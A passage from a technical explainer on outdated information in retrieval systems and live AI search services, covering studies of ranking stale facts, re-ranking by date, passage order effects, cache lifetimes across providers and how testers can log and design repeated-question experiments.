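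score(Chicago) − score(Denver) = (t_Chicago − t_Denver) · q

The shared part cancels. The remainder depends on how the two team names happen to relate to the question's wording, not on which team is newer.

In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) measured how often search ranked an outdated version first, using 892 facts from TempLAMA that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as who coached a team or held an office. The store contained every version of each fact as a short sentence. Murshed tuned the search settings on 424 facts and tested on the other 468. Searching by cosine similarity between vectors put an outdated sentence first for 53.0% of the test questions and the current one first for 46.4%. Keyword search put an outdated sentence first for 59.2%.

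In Murshed's test, the current version came first for 48% of the facts with two versions and 29% of those with three or more. These figures are similar to what chance would produce, since a search that orders k versions of a fact at random puts the current one first with probability 1/k.

Similarity is no better at showing that two stored statements conflict. Yadav compared 22 contradictions and 32 restatements with the original statements. The average similarity was 0.81 for the contradictions and 0.80 for the restatements. A plausible explanation is that changing a port number from 8000 to 8080, for example, alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does. However, the sample is small and Yadav sells an alternative.

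Ouyang and colleagues found the same problem in a search engine that held current and earlier versions of Wikipedia articles. Without weighting for age, the top five results included a current document for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. Of the two vector models they tested, the one that found more current passages also found more outdated ones.

### When the answers repeat and when they vary

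Suppose the search returns both the Denver page and the Chicago page on every run. Let r be the share of runs in which the Denver page comes first, and let s be the probability that the model gives the answer on the first page. Then

P(Denver) = r·s + (1 − r)(1 − s)

The table shows four invented cases in which the model always names one of the two teams.

| Order of the pages | Probability of following the first page | Denver | Chicago | Agreement rate |
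|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denver always first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Chicago always first | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| Each first in half the runs | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Denver always first | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Presenting the retrieved pages in a fixed order can make an agent repeat the old answer even when the new page is also in its context. The answers vary if the order changes between runs, or if the order is fixed but the model doesn't consistently favor one page.

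Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these situations. Suppose the old page always comes first for half of the time-shifted questions and the new page always comes first for the rest. If the model follows the first page 90% of the time, accuracy is 0.5 and the agreement rate is 0.82. With ten runs and a threshold of nine, about 37% of the questions would count as consistent outdated errors. If the order instead changed at random on every run, accuracy would still be 0.5, but the agreement rate would drop to 0.5 and only about 1% of the questions would count.

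Even on an unchanged index, the order can change if the agent words its queries differently or if two scores are nearly tied. Murshed warns of a bug that makes the software break ties differently each time it starts, which changed the result on one question between runs.

A fixed rule for ties has the opposite effect, since it can favour the same old version every time. Graphiti, an open-source memory system for agents, keeps a stored fact but marks it as invalid when a newer statement contradicts it. Its default search returns valid and invalid facts together and breaks ties between versions by the order in which they entered the store. In Murshed's test on 150 facts, an invalid version ranked above a valid one for 96 questions. The current version came first for only 35% of questions, fewer than with plain vector search. Graphiti had already recorded most of the changes, so moving the valid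 facts to the front raised this share to 83%, and the accuracy of a model that read the results rose from 59% to 89%.

The model may also abstain when it finds a contradiction. When the store held both the old and new names of a function, Yadav's ordinary retrieval system gave the old name for 10% of questions if it could abstain and 40% if it had to answer. With a mixed index, a high agreement rate may therefore partly reflect repeated abstentions.

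### Re-ranking by date

One remedy is to sort the best matches by date. Murshed took the two statements most similar to each question and put the newer one first. This raised the share of questions with a current statement in first place from 46.4% to 92.5%. But sorting doesn't remove outdated statements, so for 97% of the questions the top five still contained both a current and an outdated version.

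The improvement also depends on how often a fact has changed. Re-ranking put the current version first 97% of the time for facts with two versions, but only 53% of the time for facts with three or more, because the two best matches may both be outdated. Including more candidates would cover more versions but also let in newer statements about other facts. Reliable dates are essential too. When Murshed shuffled the dates among the statements, the share of current versions ranked first fell back to 48.4%, almost the same as without re-ranking.

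Ouyang and colleagues instead lowered each document's score gradually with age, which changes which documents reach the top five as well as their order. This cut the share of questions with an outdated document in the top five from 88% to 50%, but the share with a current document also fell, from 87% to 70%. One likely reason is that penalizing age also removes old documents that are still correct.

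Better ranking does not always improve answers. Murshed gave two models the top five statements, without dates, and had them answer the questions. Re-ranking raised GLM-4.6's accuracy from 61.1% to 67.7% but lowered Qwen2.5 14B's from 55.8% to 32.9%. To find out why, Murshed built prompts that controlled the mix and order of statements. The results are below.

| Statements in the prompt | Qwen2.5 14B, no dates | GLM-4.6, no dates | Qwen2.5 14B, with years | GLM-4.6, with years |
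|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current only | 99.1% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 98.5% |
| Current, then outdated | 31.4% | 59.2% | 92.5% | 93.8% |
| Outdated, then current | 85.0% | 63.7% | 97.0% | 97.2% |
| Outdated only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Without dates, Qwen usually gave the answer that appeared last in the prompt. The re-ranker had moved the current statement first, which is the worst position for this model. When Murshed reversed the order of the same five statements, Qwen's accuracy with re-ranking rose from 32.9% to 70.3%.

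When two undated sentences place a person on different teams, even a careful human reader would have to guess which is newer. The low scores on undated text therefore show how a model guesses without dates, and are not evidence that it reasons badly about time.

### Identical first results, different answers

Murshed also compared two ways of storing facts. The full store keeps every version of a fact, while the pruned store replaces a statement when a newer one about the same fact arrives. Both identify the person or organisation named in the question and put the newest statement about it first, so they returned the same first statement for all 468 questions, whether it was current or outdated. They differed only in the next four places, where the full store usually had older versions of the fact and the pruned store had statements about other things.

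Both stores returned the current statement as the first result for 98.9% of questions, so a test that checked only the first result would rate them as equal. But Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy was 65.6 points lower with the full store than with the pruned one (32.7% against 98.3%), and GLM-4.6's was 29.5 points lower (68.4% against 97.9%). Knowledge from training cannot explain the high scores, because without any documents Qwen answered 8.8% of questions correctly and GLM 24.4%.

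Checking whether the current statement is anywhere in the top five results would be even more misleading, because it favours the full store, which never discards anything. Murshed proposes measuring the share of questions for which the top five contain both a current and an outdated version. This was 99.8% for the full store and zero for the pruned one. But searches that return only outdated versions also score zero, because their results don't conflict, so testers also have to record whether the current version is present.

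Both gaps nearly disappeared when Murshed added the year to each statement. Qwen then scored 98.3% with either store, and GLM's two scores differed by 1.5 points. Showing the dates is almost as good as removing the old versions, provided the dates are right and the sentences are as simple as these.

Pruning also removes the effect of statement order. Reversing the five statements from ordinary vector search changed 213 of Qwen's 468 answers, but accuracy rose by 0.6 points because the gains and losses almost cancelled out. With the pruned stores that Murshed tested this way, no answers changed. Murshed used one answer per question without random sampling, so the experiment doesn't measure variation between ordinary runs. But if a search produced each order half the time, two runs would agree only half the time on those 213 questions, and average agreement across the whole set would be about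 0.77.

Pruning works only if the software recognises that two statements are about the same fact. A version that relied on exact names put the current statement first for 97% of questions when every statement used the full name. That fell to 17% when later statements used short forms wherever one existed, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard.

A store that cleans up a mixed index by keeping only the latest arrival will replace a new fact with an old one if the old report arrives late. When Murshed made this happen for a tenth of the facts, the share of facts for which a current statement came first fell from 97% to 88%. For the affected facts, the store held only the outdated version, so the model had no contradiction to alert it and could consistently give the outdated answer.

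### Passages with dates can still mislead

Ouyang and colleagues included dates in their prompts, but a single outdated passage still lowered performance considerably. Their score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of harmful ones. Llama 3.1 70B scored 89.1 when given the current passage and one distracting passage, which resembles the question but doesn't help answer it. The model scored 73.0 when an outdated passage replaced the distracting one. Adding more distracting passages had hardly any effect, and the model still scored 88.0 with six of them and no outdated passage.

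The next table shows how the scores changed with the order of the passages. Every prompt contained one current and one outdated passage.

| Model | Newest first | Oldest first | Newest first, five distracting passages | Oldest first, five distracting passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.9 | 61.0 | 75.1 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.6 | 44.6 | 32.5 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.8 | 61.5 | −2.8 | 44.0 |

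Qwen's scores range from 61.5 to −2.8, mostly because of passage order. Reversing the passages changed the score by 54 points with no distracting passages and by 47 with five. Like the larger Qwen model in Murshed's experiment, this one did better when the current passage came last. Llama 70B did better when the current passage came first, so no single order suits every model.

Dates helped the models much less here than in Murshed's experiment. The material may explain some of the difference. Murshed's models read one-sentence statements, each with the year it was valid. Ouyang and colleagues used Wikipedia passages with edit dates, which can be as little as a month apart and only roughly indicate when a fact changed. Their smallest model was also half the size of Murshed's Qwen model.

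Ouyang and colleagues asked the models separately whether each passage was current. Llama 70B answered 93% of questions correctly when it had judged both passages correctly, and 25% when it had judged both wrongly. The judgments may not be the cause of this gap, because some changes are harder to understand. Recognising only the outdated passage was not enough to avoid mistakes, as 36% of the answers in those cases were harmful, compared with 23% when the model had recognised only the current passage.

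### Newer models with web search

Recent models seem to handle outdated pages that carry a date better. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 144 questions about fast-changing facts, taken from FreshQA and two harder sets. Web search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 48.6% to 70.1%, the highest score in the test.

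The team then examined the wrong answers of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They checked whether the search had found the necessary evidence, and reran each question with only the pages known to contain the answer. If the model now succeeded, they added the other retrieved pages and tried again. A failure at this last step means the extra pages caused the error. For GPT-5.4, 89% of the failures involved a problem in reading or weighing the evidence, and 28% involved a poor query or a failed search. The figures for Gemini were 100% and 23%, and some failures involved both kinds of problem. A model can therefore answer incorrectly even when the index contains the right page and the search finds it.

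To test which documents lower accuracy, Hu and colleagues built fixed sets of documents for the same questions. With only the right documents, GPT-5.4 mini answered 70.8% correctly. Adding up to 20 outdated documents, all with dates where known, lowered this to 64.6%, a loss of nine questions out of 144. When half of the added documents instead answered a slightly different question, accuracy fell to 55.6%. Many of these were newer than the right document, so choosing the latest date no longer worked. For Varga, a recent page about a namesake could cause the same kind of error, which would count as "other wrong" rather than superseded.

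Swapping the timestamps of correct and outdated documents lowered accuracy by 7.3 points. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that models depend heavily on timestamps, but most answers did not change, perhaps because the documents' text contains other clues to their age.

Unlike in the two earlier studies, the position of the right document made no clear difference. On 64 questions, GPT-5.4 mini scored 59.4% with it at the beginning, 57.8% in the middle and 60.9% at the end. A sample this size could easily miss a small effect, but not one as large as Qwen2.5 7B's. The model reasoned at length before answering, which may have made it less sensitive to order. Other current models may still be sensitive to it, particularly cheaper ones that answer directly.

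These results don't show how consistent the answers were. Hu and colleagues label a failure "randomness" when none of their checks could reproduce or explain it. They base the label on single reruns with altered documents, so it is weak evidence of how often the same question would get a different answer.

### What testers need to record

For every run on a mixed index, testers should save the text of each retrieved passage, the order in which the model read the passages, and the dates shown with them. Suppose an agent with the September copy answers the Varga question ten times, and the log looks like this:

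| Runs | Pages in the order the model read them | Dates shown | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | New roster page, old season preview | None | Chicago |
| 3 | Old season preview, new roster page | None | Denver |
| 2 | New roster page only | None | Chicago |

In the log, every run with the same pages in the same order has the same answer, which suggests that the variation comes from the search, though three runs are too few to be sure. The answers alone give an agreement rate of 48/90, or 0.53, which could also result from random variation in the model. The testers can check the cause by freezing the two pages and running the question ten times in each order, first without dates and then with them.

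Checking a document's text is safer than relying on its identifier. An older release of Mem0, another memory system, sometimes labelled a stored entry as updated without rewriting it. Going by the labels, Murshed found that the current fact ranked first for 91% of 150 questions, but the text of the first-ranked entry stated that fact for only 57%. A later release stored new facts without replacing old ones, so the log should also include the software version.

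Testers can also use the log when they compare two copies of an index. If the model still answers "Denver" to some questions with the September copy, they can separate the runs in which the new page was missing from those in which the model read both pages and chose the old one. A fresh sync might supply the missing page, but it wouldn't fix the other runs unless it also removed the old preview.

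## Outdated copies in live search services

Testers who run their own search software can log every page a model reads. Users of a commercial search service can't see most of that log. The service often answers from a stored copy of a web page, and users usually can't see how old the copy is.

The companies' documentation gives only partial information about outdated copies. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the tool stores the pages it fetches and may return an older version than the one online. Developers who use it through the API receive the time at which it retrieved each page. The citations described in OpenAI's *Web search* contain an address, a title and a position in the text, but no retrieval time. Some organisations use a version of ChatGPT that searches only stored pages. According to OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*, the date of a copy may be missing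 in this version, and no particular page has a guaranteed refresh schedule. Google's *URL context* describes a tool that looks in an internal index first and fetches the live page only if the index doesn't have it.

Classmethod's *Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* describes a case from July 2026 that a stored copy may explain. A developer asked Claude how large a table in a Slack message could be, and Claude answered 101 rows and 10,000 characters. Slack's documentation gave the limits as 201 rows and 20,000 characters. Claude cited the right page but repeated the lower figures even after the developer switched Claude models. The developer suspected an old copy but found no way to bypass the cache in the chat app, so the cause remains uncertain.

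### Planting codes in a page

In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) measured from the outside how long live search services keep copies of web pages. They ran their tests between 15 September and 10 November 2026. For the controlled tests, they built two websites where they could change any page and see every request to the servers. They used these sites to test OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which develops the Grok models. Google's tool failed too often on the sites to give usable results.

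Each test page contained codes that a model could not have guessed or learned in training. A program computed each code from a secret key, the page's identifier, the code's place on the page and the page's version. Changing a page therefore changed its codes, making the old code the superseded answer and the new code the current one.

Chen and colleagues first asked a service about a page, which made the service fetch it. They then changed the page without changing its address, waited, and asked for a different code on the same page. The service couldn't repeat its first answer, because that answer didn't contain the code they now wanted. Comparing the second answer with the server log shows what happened:

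| Code in the answer | New request in the log | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Old | No | The service reused a copy from before the change |
| Old | Yes | The service fetched the new page but answered from the old one |
| New | Yes | The service fetched the new page and used it |
| New | No | The service reused a copy from after the change |

OpenAI's search service began giving updated answers about 30 minutes after the change. Anthropic's and xAI's services could give outdated answers for a day or more, and Anthropic's kept every copy of an ordinary web page for over three days.

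Even after OpenAI's tool had fetched the updated page, about 60% of its follow-up answers still contained the old version. These answers used about a third fewer input tokens than the updated ones and took less time, as if the model had never received the new page. Chen and colleagues suggest that the tool answers from its existing copy and that the fetch only replaces that copy for the next question, but they could not inspect the tool to check.

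If the first run changes what later runs read, repeated runs are not independent. Suppose a tester asks ten times about Varga's team after the stored roster page has expired. The service might answer Denver on the first run and Chicago on the other nine. That would look like random variation in the model, although the order of the runs explains it completely. Testers should therefore record the time and position of every run.

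Asking about a page often did not preserve an old copy of it. For OpenAI and xAI, Chen and colleagues compared pages they asked about repeatedly with pages they left alone, and the services had fetched both kinds again by the same final check.

Publishers have little control over the delay. A website can send a Cache-Control header to specify how long others may reuse a page. Chen and colleagues tried 19 settings, and OpenAI and xAI behaved the same under all of them. Anthropic also ignored the header until mid-October, when it began refetching pages marked "no-store" for every question.

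The services also stored failures. When a page returned an error and later worked, Anthropic's service kept reporting it as broken and did not fetch it again during the test, which lasted roughly 11 hours. One old failure can therefore make an agent decline to answer on every run, and its abstentions would look like consistent caution.

### Counters that only rise

An ordinary time-shifted question shows only whether a copy was made before or after one change. A counter that never falls can show the copy's age, because each value was correct for only a short time. Chen and colleagues used eight public counters, including the number of the latest item on the discussion site Hacker News, which rises about every seven seconds, and the number of blocks in the Ethereum blockchain. They asked each service for the current values every 45 minutes for about three days and recorded the true values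 every five minutes.

Let v(t) be the counter's value at time t. If a service gives the value y at time Q, the answer is out of date by

age = Q − (the last time t at which v(t) = y)

For example, an answer given at 15:00 is one hour out of date if the counter last showed that value at 14:00. For Anthropic, Chen and colleagues used the retrieval time that its API reports.

| Service | Outdated answers after a controlled page change | Typical age of counter answers |
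|---|---|---|
| Google | Not measured | Near zero |
| OpenAI | For about 30 minutes, and often after a new fetch | About 1 hour |
| xAI | For a day or more | About 8 hours |
| Anthropic | For a day or more | About 11 hours |

The figures for Anthropic and xAI are roughly as expected. If a service replaces its copy every L hours, the median age of the copy at a random moment is L/2 hours. Median ages of eight and eleven hours therefore suggest that the services replace their copies about every 16 and 22 hours.

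OpenAI's delay of about an hour is harder to explain by a copy's lifetime alone. A copy that lasts 30 minutes would have expired before the next question came 45 minutes later, so an answer from the newly fetched page should have been almost current. The delay fits better with answers that come from the copy fetched for an earlier question. This supports Chen and colleagues' explanation only indirectly, because other people's questions could also have refreshed the copies of these public counters.

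Some answers were much older than the typical ages. For a counter run by NIST, the US standards institute, Anthropic's tool mostly returned a copy from 24 October that was more than ten days old. Otherwise it returned the live value or refused. Google's answers were usually current after a successful fetch but more than a day old after a failed one. For an earthquake feed, Google gave values that the feed had never had, and Chen and colleagues excluded them. Without the record of true values, they could easily have mistaken these for very old copies.

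Ordinary web pages are much harder to use. Chen and colleagues asked the services to quote text from 90 frequently changing homepages. Each time, they asked once with the normal address and once with a random tag added to force a new fetch. They counted an answer as outdated if only the tagged version matched the live page. For OpenAI this happened on 10 pages, but on 9 others only the untagged version matched, so the answers that seemed outdated could just as well have been quotation errors. Anthropic's retrieval times gave a clearer result. About 65% of its answers for the normal addresses came from copies more than an hour old, and 7% from copies more than a week old.

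### One copy for many users

A search service can use a stored copy of a page to answer people who have never asked about that page. In every completed API trial, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reused a page fetched for one customer to answer another, and did the same across their own models. Among the consumer apps, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's app shared pages between separate accounts every time, Grok did so in two of three trials, and Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI did not.

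Sharing a copy makes it more likely that many users get the same outdated answer. Suppose a service replaces each copy every 24 hours, and ten users ask about Varga six hours after his page has changed. A copy fetched at a random time in the past 24 hours has a 75% chance of being older than the change. All ten users would therefore get the old page 75% of the time if they shared one copy, but only about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰) if each had a separate copy, fetched independently.

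Users who compared their answers would then find complete agreement, but all the answers would come from the same page. Switching to another model from the same company would not help either, which fits the developer's experience with the Slack limits.

The model could still word its answer differently or misread the page. In their audit of Reddit's AI search, Goyal and colleagues found that when two runs retrieved the same sources, 89.6% of answer pairs had nearly identical text for large communities and 74.8% for small ones. A shared copy would probably lead to similar answers in other services too, although an agent that also reads other pages might find the new answer there.

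### What repeated questions would add

Chen and colleagues measured how old the answers were, but not whether the old copies made the answers more consistent. They did no closed-book runs and would have learned little from them, because a model can't know a random code without seeing the page. They also asked for a different code each time, so an agreement rate can't be calculated.

Two other studies of live services provide parts of the missing measurement. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 200 questions that call for a list, 50 times each for two countries. Two answers to the same question named different first items 32% of the time. But many of the questions had no single right answer, and the team did not measure accuracy or switch off the search.

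In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared answers with search on and off. They ran 401 multiple-choice questions three times in each condition, in ChatGPT and through OpenAI's API. Search generally made the answers less consistent, whereas the claim predicts that an outdated index would make them more consistent. However, the questions were about social bias and safety, which a web page rarely settles the way a roster page settles which team a player is on.

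A tester who controls a page with a changing fact could combine these methods. Suppose the tester runs a basketball site whose roster page lists Varga in Denver until 8 July. The tester asks about the page before the change, so that the service stores a copy, and then collects four sets of ten answers:

| When | Search | Page the model should receive |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | On, normal address | Old page, still correct |
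| Soon after the change | Off | None |
| Soon after the change | On, normal address | Old copy, now outdated |
| Soon after the change | On, address with a new random tag | New page |

The last three sets allow the usual comparisons between no documents, an outdated copy and an up-to-date one. The first set also helps check whether the service reuses the same copy before and after the change. If it does, the agreement rate should stay about the same while accuracy falls sharply, because only the correct answer has changed.

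The tester could use the server log to identify the runs that triggered a fetch and analyse them separately. A model without search might also decline a question that contains an address because it can't open the page, so the closed-book set needs a version without the address. One page is not enough, and Busch-Geertsema and colleagues recommend measuring many questions before and after.

The model and the old copy would both be out of date in this design, so it would test steadiness much better than loss of accuracy. To measure loss of accuracy, the tester would need a model trained after the change and a service that still had a copy from before the change. Copies that last for a few days would rarely allow this.

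### Particular models, tools and dates

The delays apply to the tools Chen and colleagues tested, with their default settings. The main tests used GPT-5 mini, Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 5, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for the public pages and counters. More capable models might notice more often that a page looks old, but they would probably not receive newer copies, because the services shared copies between the models tested.

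Every question included the page's address. Most users don't give one, so the service has to search first, and its search index may be outdated. The test sites were also new, and services may treat established sites differently. This matters particularly for Google, whose tool checks its index first. Google Cloud's *URL context* warns that this index may be out of date, although the counter answers were nearly always current.

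The services can also change without notice, as Anthropic's did between 15 and 17 October. A newer version of its tool lets developers request a fresh copy by setting "use_cache" to false, though caching is on by default. Testers can get the new page with this setting instead of a random tag. As in any index comparison, they should alternate between the old and new copies.
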